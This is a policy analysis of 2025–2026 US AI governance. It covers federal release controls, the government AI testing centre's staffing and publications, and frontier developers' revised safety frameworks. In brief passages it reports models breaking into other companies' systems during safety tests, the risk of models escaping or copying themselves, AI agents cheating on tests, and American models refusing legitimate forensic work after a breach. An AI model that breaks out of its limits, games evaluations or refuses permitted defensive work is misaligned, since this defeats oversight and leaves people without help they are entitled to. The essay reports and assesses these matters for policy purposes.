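Because the NSA's test focuses on cyber capabilities, a model that is exceptionally helpful with biology but only average at hacking might pass it. This gap may be smaller in practice because the companies' most capable general models tend to be good at coding, and the testing centre can examine biological and chemical risks under its separate agreements. Loss of control is harder to address with release controls, which do little about a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Nolan (2026) reports that three developers had disclosed by early August that their models had broken into other companies' systems during safety tests.

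Anthropic's case shows why critics fear political use of federal control over releases. The company was already fighting the Pentagon, which had designated it a "supply chain risk" in February after a dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted on the use of its models. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export directive, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that a judge in August called the government's earlier actions "illegal and baseless". But in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. Neither ruling establishes why the Commerce Department acted in June.

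Some signs also suggest that the June restrictions were about security. The administration soon asked the same of OpenAI, which was not in a similar fight with it, and let Anthropic's models return within three weeks. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. He worries that officials could abuse the power, for example by giving one political party early access to a model or delaying a competitor of a company in which the president's family had invested.

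Abuse of that kind could make a catastrophe more likely by discouraging candour. Anthropic publicly warned about Mythos, and two months later it had to switch off the model's successor for all customers. A company that expects officials to use bad news against it has a reason to look less hard for dangers, or to share less of what it finds. The government could also use its control over releases to demand weaker safeguards as a condition of approval. There is no public evidence that companies have held back in this way or that the government has made such a demand.

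### The critics who call the controls excessive

Both companies also argue that too much control can make people less safe. OpenAI says that limited access keeps the best tools from network defenders and ordinary customers. Every week of delay leaves defenders with weaker models, while attackers can still use whatever is available. Staged release partly addresses this problem, since Anthropic itself gave Mythos to defenders first and the June order follows a similar plan. How well it works depends on who the trusted partners are, which the government will not disclose.

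A stronger objection, from Anthropic, is that a rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied consistently, stop nearly all new frontier models, because no company can prevent every jailbreak. Officials would have to halt the industry or choose which companies to exempt, and such choices invite favouritism. Critics who find the controls too strict and those who find them too political share this concern.

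Anthropic nevertheless wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process based on technical facts. Conner wants Congress to provide a temporary power of this kind, with compulsory disclosure and court review. He regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. Without such a law, the controls have the same weakness as the 2023 order, because the sitting president can drop them as quickly as he adopted them.

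## Whether government lost the capacity to respond

The interventions of June 2026 depended on officials who were able to judge what a new model could do, and on companies that let them examine it. *Preparedness capacity* means the staff, expertise, legal powers and working relations that a government needs to respond to a dangerous AI development. If the opportunity turn reduced this capacity, it may have raised the risk of catastrophe without any visible failure. The record is mixed. The US testing centre kept skilled testers and gained access to more companies' models, but it went through several leaders and spoke publicly much less. The agency that defends critical infrastructure against hackers lost a third of its staff.

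A government can lose capacity much faster than it can build it. A team that hires ten people a year needs four years to reach forty, and a round of layoffs can halve it in a day. Neglect also looks like a sensible saving until an emergency comes. If the chance of an AI emergency is 10% a year, a government that neglects its preparations for three years still has a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of facing no emergency in that time.

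AI expertise is especially slow to build. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. The federation proposes a government-sponsored laboratory outside the civil service, which could pay more. Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up, long enough for AI companies to release several generations of models.

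This capacity consists of staff, technical skill, access to models, legal powers and companies' trust. These do not all decline at the same time, and a government that lacks only one of them can still fail to respond. Other agencies can lend staff within weeks, but few people know how to bring out a model's full capabilities. The government needs developers' consent to access unreleased models, and only Congress can add to its legal powers. Companies are more likely to share bad news with officials they expect to treat them fairly.

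### The testing centre under three names

| | AI Safety Institute (AISI) | CAISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2023 to June 2025 | June 2025 to September 2026 | Since autumn 2026 |
| Leaders | Elizabeth Kelly, until February 2025 | In 2026: Collin Burns (four days), Chris Fall (three months), Arvind Raman (acting) | Arvind Raman (acting) |
| Yearly funding | About $10 million | $10 million, plus part of a $10 million loan | $10 million |
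| Developers with testing agreements | 2 | 5 from May 2026 | At least 5 |
| Stated focus | AI safety and trust | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models | The same |

Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) and FedScoop's reporting at the time suggested that the first renaming would leave the centre's main duties largely unchanged. The second renaming was part of the government-wide change of vocabulary, which the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page traces to an order of 29 September 2026.

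Some of the tasks that MeriTalk listed for the centre in June 2025 concern competition more than catastrophic risk. The centre was to compare American and foreign systems, look for hidden backdoors in foreign ones, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The last task is in tension with testing, because a frank report on a dangerous American model would give foreign regulators a reason to restrict it.

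The centre's list of example risks does not include loss of control, but it continued related work. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The research blog on the centre's NIST page includes a post about cheating in tests of AI agents.

Leadership was much less stable. Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The site also counts 73 layoffs at NIST, but does not show how many of those people tested AI models. In April 2026 the White House removed Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Fall took over and resigned in July. Axios' *Trump AI security agency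 head resigns* (2026) reports that Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, would also run the centre.

Burns's removal may have done more damage than the vacancy. Much of the world's expertise in frontier models is concentrated in a handful of companies, so a government that rejects people because of a quarrel with their former employer shrinks an already small pool of candidates. Other candidates may decide the job is not worth the pay cut.

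### Money and people

The centre has always been small. Senator Chuck Schumer announced $10 million for the institute in March 2024. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that ABC News carried that November, gives the same figure for its yearly allocation, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. The ratios probably differ because Transformer counts the loan, which raises the American total to about $15 million.

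The American centre's headcount is less certain, but it is probably a few dozen people. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, and UK AISI says it has over 100 technical staff. The American centre's budget is consistent with that estimate. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in salary and overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

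IFP estimated in May 2026 that the centre would need $26 million a year for a minimal version and $84 million to carry out everything the Action Plan asks of it on readiness. The White House had requested $27 million for the 2027 budget year, in a plan it prepared before Mythos appeared. That was nearly twice the centre's current funding, so the administration probably did not want to close it. In the House, a bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise only $20 million, because spending rules prevented its supporters from proposing more.

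The centre's budget did not grow, but it was not cut. Compared with January 2025, the shift to AI opportunity therefore cost the centre little money. The loss looks larger if a safety-minded government would have expanded the budget as models improved, but Congress was no more generous when Biden was president.

### What the centre tested and published

The best evidence that little changed is the government's continued testing of AI models. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied models with reduced or no safeguards, which let testers see what the underlying models could do. Specialists from other agencies took part through a task force called TRAINS, and the agreements allowed tests on classified systems. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier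 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that CAISI had been expected to turn towards accelerating AI but kept testing.

Publication was disrupted more, because officials told the centre in June 2026 to pause its public reports. Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a U.S. Senate letter (2026), arguing that open findings help outside researchers and that leading AI companies trusted the centre's experts.

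The pause was only partial. In July the centre released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026) and, with its British counterpart, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Both models are Chinese, as were the DeepSeek models in the two evaluations that Budd cited. In late 2024 the American and British institutes had jointly tested two American models and published the results. By November 2026, according to the Associated Press, the centre had stopped publishing its research. Some of its work still reached the public through partners. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) describes a test of chemistry risks that the AI company Scale released in October.

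In an August letter, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) raised a different omission, asking why the centre had stopped publishing the findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models that the Action Plan called for. The centre's silence about its tests of American models matters more for catastrophic risk, because outsiders cannot check those tests.

The GLM-5.2 assessment also gives an idea of how fast the centre works. Z.ai released the model's weights on 16 June and the centre finished its work on 8 July, by which time anyone could have been running the model for three weeks. The centre found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. When a company releases an open-weight model without giving early access, even good testers can only tell the government what it now has to defend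 against.

### Who the staff answer to

In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

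On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff were informally answering to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

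No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. The defenders also have a point, because the centre's results had little influence on the decisions of June 2026, and advisers who work nearby are harder to ignore. But under an informal arrangement, outsiders have no clear record of who saw a result and who asked for changes. When the centre published its reports, a company or researcher could at least have challenged a suspicious one.

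### What held and what was missing in 2026

The government drew on this capacity in 2026 to respond to cyber-capable models. IFP argues that it was largely unprepared for Mythos, despite more than a year of warnings that models were nearing this level of skill. The White House hurriedly assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the model's release, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services, still had no access to it. The National Security Agency was reportedly already using it, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

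The June order then gave CISA, the NSA and the Treasury joint responsibility for the classified tests of cyber capabilities. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and had been without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The White House wanted to cut its budget by a further $700 million. The same paper reports that the NSA had kept most of its staff but lost leaders in a political purge, and that the Treasury knew about threats to banks but lacked the expertise to lead on AI. The order gave the Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre, only a consulting role. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that some officials thought the order was handing the centre's existing work to a new group.

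CISA is the clearest case of lost capacity, and that loss matters in any emergency where an AI model attacks infrastructure. It is weaker evidence that the shift to AI opportunity was responsible, because the administration was shrinking much of the federal workforce at the time and might well have cut CISA whatever it thought about AI safety.

The testing centre kept its skill and access, but its results did not seem to affect decisions much. Transformer reports that the centre's director was briefed on the abilities of Anthropic's model and that his staff appear to have tested it days before the government forced it offline. The decision resulted from a contest among cabinet members, White House staff, business leaders and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Transformer also notes that the documents published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute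 and none found by the American centre. The centre may have reported its findings privately, so this is a poor measure of its skill, but it suggests that the British testers had more visible influence on the companies.

Existing law gave the government enough power to stop a release, as the Anthropic directive showed, but the government lacked a settled way of using that power. In August, two months after the directive, five Democratic senators who follow the subject still had to ask in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) which agencies evaluated a model's risk, what evidence justified a restriction, and how a company could appeal.

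According to the same letter, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, the victim had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because American models kept refusing to help with the forensic work. A prepared government might have arranged for vetted responders to get less restricted models.

Not all of these organisational failures were new. The 2023 order also lacked a procedure for deciding what to do about an alarming test result. Because of the shift to AI opportunity, the government did not make building one a priority for about 17 months. It is uncertain whether another administration would have used that time better.

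### Three earlier cases

American governments have let other kinds of expertise go before. The consequences are disputed in each case, partly because investigators could not observe what would have happened if the government had kept the expertise.

Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding, but never repealed the law that created it. The office had about 140 permanent staff, cost roughly $20 million a year and had produced some 750 reports on scientific and technical questions since the 1970s. The new Republican majority thought it was slow and that other bodies could do its work. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, began a small replacement programme in 2002 but did not set up a full team until 2019.

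That year, a review requested by Congress from the National Academy of Public Administration found that lawmakers still lacked some of the technical advice they needed. It recommended strengthening existing agencies instead of reviving the office. Some House Democrats disagreed and tried unsuccessfully to fund a revival. No inquiry has traced a particular disaster to the closure. The case shows that even a small budget cut can take a long time to reverse, but the office advised lawmakers and did not respond to emergencies. Many of its studies also took a year or more, which would be too slow to keep up with frontier models.

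The White House pandemic directorate is a closer match. President Barack Obama's staff created it after the Ebola epidemic of 2014, and in 2018 the national security adviser John Bolton merged it into a larger directorate. In March 2020 its former head, Beth Cameron, wrote in the *Washington Post* that closing it had contributed to the slow federal response to COVID-19. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate, replied in the same newspaper that the reorganisation had kept the expertise and removed duplication.

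*Historically Unprepared*, a 2022 report by the Democratic staff of the Senate homeland security committee, spread the blame much more widely, over years of underinvestment and mistakes early in the pandemic. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had plenty of experts but sent out faulty test kits, one of the worst early failures. The Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' readiness for epidemics, had ranked the United States first only months before.

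The testing centre was in a somewhat similar position in 2026, with able staff but others making the decisions. The pandemic case also suggests caution about the House bill that would write the centre into law. Congress created a White House pandemic office by statute in December 2022, but press reports in 2025 described it as almost unstaffed.

Bank supervision before the failures of 2023 offers the most detailed evidence. A 2018 law relaxed requirements for many banks with less than $250 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve then loosened its own rules. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve vice chair who led its review of the failure, mainly blamed the bank's managers but also found that supervisors had been slow to act. The bank had 31 open warnings from supervisors when it failed, about three times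 the average for similar banks. Barr concluded that looser rules and pressure for gentler supervision had made examiners less assertive.

Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, denied that his policies had caused the failure. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, questioned the review's independence and called for an outside investigation. In a separate report, the Government Accountability Office also blamed bad management and supervisors' failure to escalate problems in time, but it did not determine how much the change of policy had contributed. Staffing was a more direct problem at Signature Bank, which failed two days later. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation found that it had struggled for years to fill examiners' posts in New York.

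In AI, as in banking, a change of tone at the top can weaken oversight even when most of the rules and staff remain. A bank examiner or model tester who expects no support from above may fail to follow up on a warning. But the bank examiners had legal powers they could have used, and the testing centre has none. The government also had decades of practice in dealing with failed banks, and it guaranteed all deposits at both banks within three days of the first failure. It has no comparable routine for an escaped model or an engineered pathogen.

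## Whether developers relaxed their safety practices

Government testers have access to a frontier model for a few weeks at most. The developer does nearly everything else that protects the public from it, including filtering its answers and guarding its weights. In February 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Venkatasubramanian both expected the revocation of the 2023 order to encourage companies to relax this work. Company documents from the almost two years since then show that developers did weaken several promises about what they would do with future, more dangerous models. But most leading American companies kept or strengthened the safeguards on their existing models, and some published far more about them. Federal policy contributed to the most important of the weakened promises, Anthropic's, but there is little sign that it influenced the others.

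### What would count as evidence

If companies relaxed their safety practices because the government stopped asking for them, they should have done so after January 2025, or at the earliest after Trump's campaign promise to cancel the order. The reasons they gave should be consistent with this explanation. American companies should also have relaxed their practices more than Chinese and European ones, which were less exposed to US policy.

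Each of these tests has a weakness. Competition also intensified after January 2025, so timing alone is weak evidence that the policy shift was the cause. Companies prefer explanations that flatter them and are unlikely to admit that they test less because nobody is checking. Foreign companies might also relax their safety practices to keep up with American rivals that had relaxed theirs, which would hide a real effect of US policy.

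The government's revocation ended little more than a reporting duty, so developers mostly lost a reason to expect stricter rules in future. This is therefore likely to have affected their long-range promises more than their daily practice.

### OpenAI's 2025 framework

OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, on 15 April 2025, 12 weeks after the revocation. Fortune (2025) contrasts it with the earlier version, under which OpenAI could release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower with safeguards in place. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to such harm. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes to severe harm, needs safeguards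 during development too. An internal group of safety leaders judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

The new version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit the clause, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

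OpenAI removed persuasion, such as the use of a model to spread disinformation, from the framework and said it would handle this risk through its usage rules and its investigations of misuse. A forum post from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the framework's structure more sensible and welcomes the attention to models that might misbehave inside the company. But it objects that OpenAI hardly said how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

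The timing fits the policy explanation, but OpenAI's stated reasons do not. In its announcement, OpenAI cited lessons from testing, a sharper focus on the worst risks, and models that improve too often for slow manual tests, but it did not mention any change in government policy. The clause about rivals suggests OpenAI was thinking about competition, and Anthropic had adopted a similar clause before Trump was elected.

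Persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary Preparedness Framework, later reappeared in a framework it wrote for regulators. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets California's law and the EU code, while describing the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new document includes risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", the same four risks that the EU code singles out.

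### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 was the first safety framework of this kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy linked dangerous capabilities to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that Anthropic had to have in place before going further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's measures kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Many people understood this as a promise to stop if safety work fell behind.

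On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which made the following changes:

- The language implying that Anthropic would pause is gone.
- The policy sets out safeguards only for the next level of capability, where the old one covered two levels ahead.
- Security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights is now a recommendation for the whole industry. It used to be Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models.
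- One threshold for AI systems that can automate AI research replaces two, and it corresponds to the higher of them. Anthropic no longer has to write an "affirmative case" at the lower threshold, explaining how it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels.
- Nuclear and radiological weapons are no longer among the listed risks.

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It still commits to its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do. It also added conditional promises, which appear in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If Anthropic clearly leads the field with a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay further work until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match them or wait. If at least one close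 competitor lacks strong protections, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing, even though a race is most dangerous in that situation.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic has given the most direct evidence of any company that the shift in federal policy affected its safety commitments. Anthropic (2026) lists three problems that together made its old safety policy unworkable. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they made a weak case for action by other companies or governments. Second, the policy's higher levels required protections that no company could achieve alone. Third, there was "an anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic had hoped that by the time models reached those levels, governments would see the danger and make everyone adopt the same safeguards. Instead, it wrote, policy had shifted towards competitiveness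 and growth. In a statement that Firstpost relays from Business Insider, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic therefore lacked common rules that the United States had never had, and the political shift removed no rule in force in January 2025 that the pause promise depended on. Without the shift, however, Anthropic might well have kept the promise, because a safety-minded government might have set common rules by 2026, and keeping the promise would have carried less commercial risk if Anthropic's rivals had faced the same limits. Congress would still have had to act.

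Politics was also a convenient explanation, since it put part of the responsibility on someone else. The other two problems would have remained under any president. Anthropic quotes a report by the think tank RAND that calls the highest level of security for model weights, designed to stop theft by the most capable states, "currently not possible".

The timing of the rewrite fits rising capability better than politics. It came 13 months after the revocation but only two weeks after Anthropic acknowledged difficulty with one of its own thresholds. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult (Anthropic, 2026). The rewrite dropped that threshold. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's related argument that burdensome duties at each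 threshold gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached one.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy also loosened some requirements while Biden was president. In October 2024, three weeks before the presidential election, Anthropic doubled the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. Originally, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October version also let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, although Anthropic promised to press the US government to regulate in that case.

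In May 2025, Anthropic also decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it activated the standard for the first time. Anthropic explained that the relevant threats did not depend much on employees stealing a model. That explanation is reasonable, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as the company had to meet it.

Critics disagree about how much the pause promise mattered. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer trusted safety commitments from any laboratory. Williams and Freund were less worried, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They still think the promise made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. They also fear that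 other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new disclosures.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind revised its safety framework in February and September 2025. The September version covered more dangers, including models that manipulate people or resist being shut down. The company was less reliable in reporting on the safety of its models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a first, brief safety document about three weeks later. Google explained that the March release had been experimental.

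Meta published its first safety framework on 3 February 2025, two weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Under the framework, Meta would stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk it could not reduce. Meta had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework by the Paris summit, so it kept a commitment made under Biden despite the change of government.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, came closest to what the pessimists had predicted. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months. In July it released Grok 4, its most capable model, without a safety report, and published one in August. But xAI was founded only in 2023 and had done poorly in outside assessments before Trump took office, so it had little established practice to relax.

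Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that expert reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier promises to pause by the summer of 2026. The shift across all four companies suggests a common cause. Federal policy may be one, but the companies also faced the same competitors and were approaching the capability levels at which their promises would have required them to pause.

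### Shorter tests

The Decoder notes that OpenAI's revision of its framework in April 2025 coincided with reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days, when it had once given them months. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so nearly two years of that period fell during Biden's presidency. The Washington Post had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week.

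A shorter period doesn't necessarily mean less testing. OpenAI said that automated tests let it check models more often, and that experts would continue to do "deep dives". Automation works well for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. It is less reassuring when testers don't know what to look for, because unexpected dangers may take weeks to find. No developer publishes how many days or staff hours it spends testing each model, so outsiders can't tell whether testing periods shrank faster after January 2025 than before.

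### What the outside graders found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. An independent panel of experts assigns the grades, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025). In the summer 2026 edition, the panel judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. The table draws on that edition (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026) and on an IEEE Spectrum article about the 2024 grades, quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. For the companies ranked between Anthropic and Meta, the article says only that they got D+ or lower.

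| Company | Country | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | China | D+ or lower | D | D− | 0.88 |
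| Alibaba Cloud | China | Not graded | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | Not graded | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

American companies' grades mostly rose during the first year of the 2025 shift, which suggests that the shift did not cause a general decline in safety. However, the institute also changed its indicators between editions. Results in the first half of 2026 were mixed. OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, so its lower grade may not mean much. xAI's fall is real, since a D requires at least 1.0 points. The grades of two of the three Chinese companies also fell, while Meta's rose, so the decline was not concentrated among the companies most exposed to US policy.

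These grades measure policies and disclosures at least as much as safety. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. A company can gain points by answering the institute's questionnaire, which five leading companies did for the first time in late 2025. Companies scored lowest in the area closest to catastrophic risk, "existential safety", which covers their preparation for systems that could escape human control. No company scored above D+ in this area, and Meta and xAI failed.

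*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. For the index, Stanford University researchers score each company on 100 indicators of what it discloses, including its training data, its risk reduction and its economic impact. In the first edition, in 2023, the top scorers among ten companies received between 47 and 54 and the lowest received 12, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

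This fall occurred partly because the researchers revised their indicators in 2025 and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But Stanford HAI describes real declines at individual companies, such as Meta's drop from 60 to 31. Mistral's score also fell, although the company is French and subject to the EU's AI Act.

The differences between companies' scores are larger than the change in the average. Stanford University (2025) describes three groups, scoring around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM at the top. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* finds that developers that sell mainly to other businesses disclose much more than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask for the information. It concludes that a company's own priorities matter more than industry-wide incentives. A change in federal policy would be one such incentive. However, much of the index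 has little to do with catastrophic risk, so a company could lose many points for hiding its training data even if it tests carefully for bioweapons.

### What grew

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, four months into Trump's term, without any federal request. They include classifiers, separate AI systems that scan a model's inputs and outputs and block help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's safety policy at the time required these safeguards once the company could no longer rule out that a model was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic also chose to withhold its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, before officials had restricted any release.

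The 2026 rewrite added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. One goal was to outperform the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal with an automated system in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

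Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to cover some models it uses internally and explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is more than 60 pages long. For years, companies had published "system cards" describing the tests of each new model, but these did not usually assess the overall danger from everything a company was running.

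Independent reviewers gained much more access. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models in early 2026, including the models' raw written reasoning. xAI did not take part. METR (2026) also reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report and expected the company to revise the public version afterwards. By August, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, roughly seven times the US testing centre's yearly budget.

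This access has already led to at least one public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could redact confidential material, and METR could disclose whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Outsiders could not have checked the company's judgment in this way in 2024.

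More disclosure does not fully replace a promise to stop, because a report of unacceptable danger reduces risk only if the company, its customers or a government acts on it. Williams and Freund similarly argue that a pause would be a much stronger warning than a report in which a company admits high risk and still justifies a release.

### Policy, competition, cost and state law

Competition explains more of the loosening than federal policy does. Anthropic's 2024 escape clause and OpenAI's 2025 clause both mention it. It also explains why reports of shorter testing go back to Biden's presidency and why foreign companies lost points too. The two causes partly overlap, since an administration that tells companies to win a race with China makes caution look like a greater disadvantage. But the companies were racing each other before Trump returned to office, and most of their closest competitors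 were American.

Cost mattered most for the promises about future models. Anthropic says that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but that the protections it later stopped committing to provide on its own might be impossible without help from governments. A promise to spend heavily once models reach a certain level of capability costs little until they approach that level. Companies would probably have revised some of these promises under any administration, though a government preparing common rules would have given them a reason to wait.

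State and European law pushed against relaxing safety practices, at least on disclosure. OpenAI wrote its second framework to comply with California and EU law, and Anthropic keeps a separate document for that purpose. These laws set a minimum that companies still had to meet after federal priorities changed. But California's law also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, because it penalizes them for breaking their published frameworks. Anthropic's rewrite came less than two months after that law took effect. The company did not cite legal exposure as a reason, and its separate compliance document makes that explanation less likely, but the timing fits it at least as well as it fits the federal shift.

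The government eventually began asking AI companies for safety commitments again. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Anthropic had by then already committed to hosting independent evaluators with access like that of employees. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators have started work. He calls for federal laws that would require such evaluators and limit the speed of the most advanced AI development at every company. Anthropic had earlier given up its promise to pause, partly because Washington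 would not regulate.

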